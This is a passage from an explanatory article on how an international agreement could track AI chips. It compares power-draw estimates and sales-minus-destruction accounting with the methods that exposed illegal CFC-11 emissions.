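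This optimism depends on owners not hiding anything. A country might declare its commercial data centres and conceal a military one, and the table's dates are based on the assumption that its authorities are trying to find every cluster. To detect such concealment, the draft relies on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at 24 hours' notice, with at most 20 a year in any country. Chips are also easier to move than building foam, which stays in place for 50 years, because a lorry can carry a significant number of servers.

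In May 2025, MIRI's research agenda listed as an open question how many chips governments could not quickly locate. The draft published that November uses a fitted curve of cluster sizes to conclude that most chips would be registered quickly. The curve comes from data on known clusters, so it is weak evidence about concealed ones.

### A substitute for air measurements

The air measurements that exposed the illegal CFC-11 worked because the atmosphere mixes everyone's emissions together. No such common pool exists for computing.

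Power use is the best candidate to replace it. Like emissions, power use reflects activity, because chips draw electricity when they run, which is when they matter. Epoch AI has used it to estimate OpenAI's stock of chips. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's main chips and an assumed mix of generations. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on computing that year and plausible rental prices, was broadly similar.

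Converting a building's power draw into a number of chips depends on the assumed chip mix as heavily as CFC estimates depended on the gas's lifetime. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a site full of actual H100s needs about 1.4. Depending on the mix, a building that draws 14 megawatts could hold the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or about 12,500, and the gap will widen as chips become more efficient. OpenAI also volunteered its number, so this was a check on a company with no reason to conceal it.

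For a secret site, inspectors would have to measure the power themselves, one building at a time. Satellites can spot large transmission lines and waste heat, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre. They rate power monitoring as useful only for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. A 14-megawatt site would be too small to notice in a national electricity total, and inspectors could not tell a banned training run from a permitted use by its power consumption.

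Sales records offer a different check, a subtraction like the one that scientists used for gas:

Missing chips = chips sold − chips destroyed − chips declared

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that manufacturers have sold 10 million chips, inspectors have certified the destruction of 1 million, and countries have declared 8.5 million. Half a million chips are missing, but if manufacturers had really sold 5 per cent more, the number would be 1 million. A small error in a large total doubles the answer, as it did for the CFC bank. Certified destruction matters because without it any missing chip could be innocently explained as one its owner threw away.

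This check has two advantages over the equivalent check for gases. First, chips can carry serial numbers, so an inspector can ask for a particular one, whereas no one can tell which factory made a molecule of CFC-11. The serial numbers need protection, though, because anyone who extracted the secret code that identifies a chip could make another device pass for it. Second, hidden production, which caused the CFC-11 rise, is much less likely. A small workshop can make CFCs, but Scher and colleagues think the supply chain for advanced chips would be hard to copy in secret. An inspector who found a shortfall would therefore first suspect that someone had smuggled old chips or failed to declare them.
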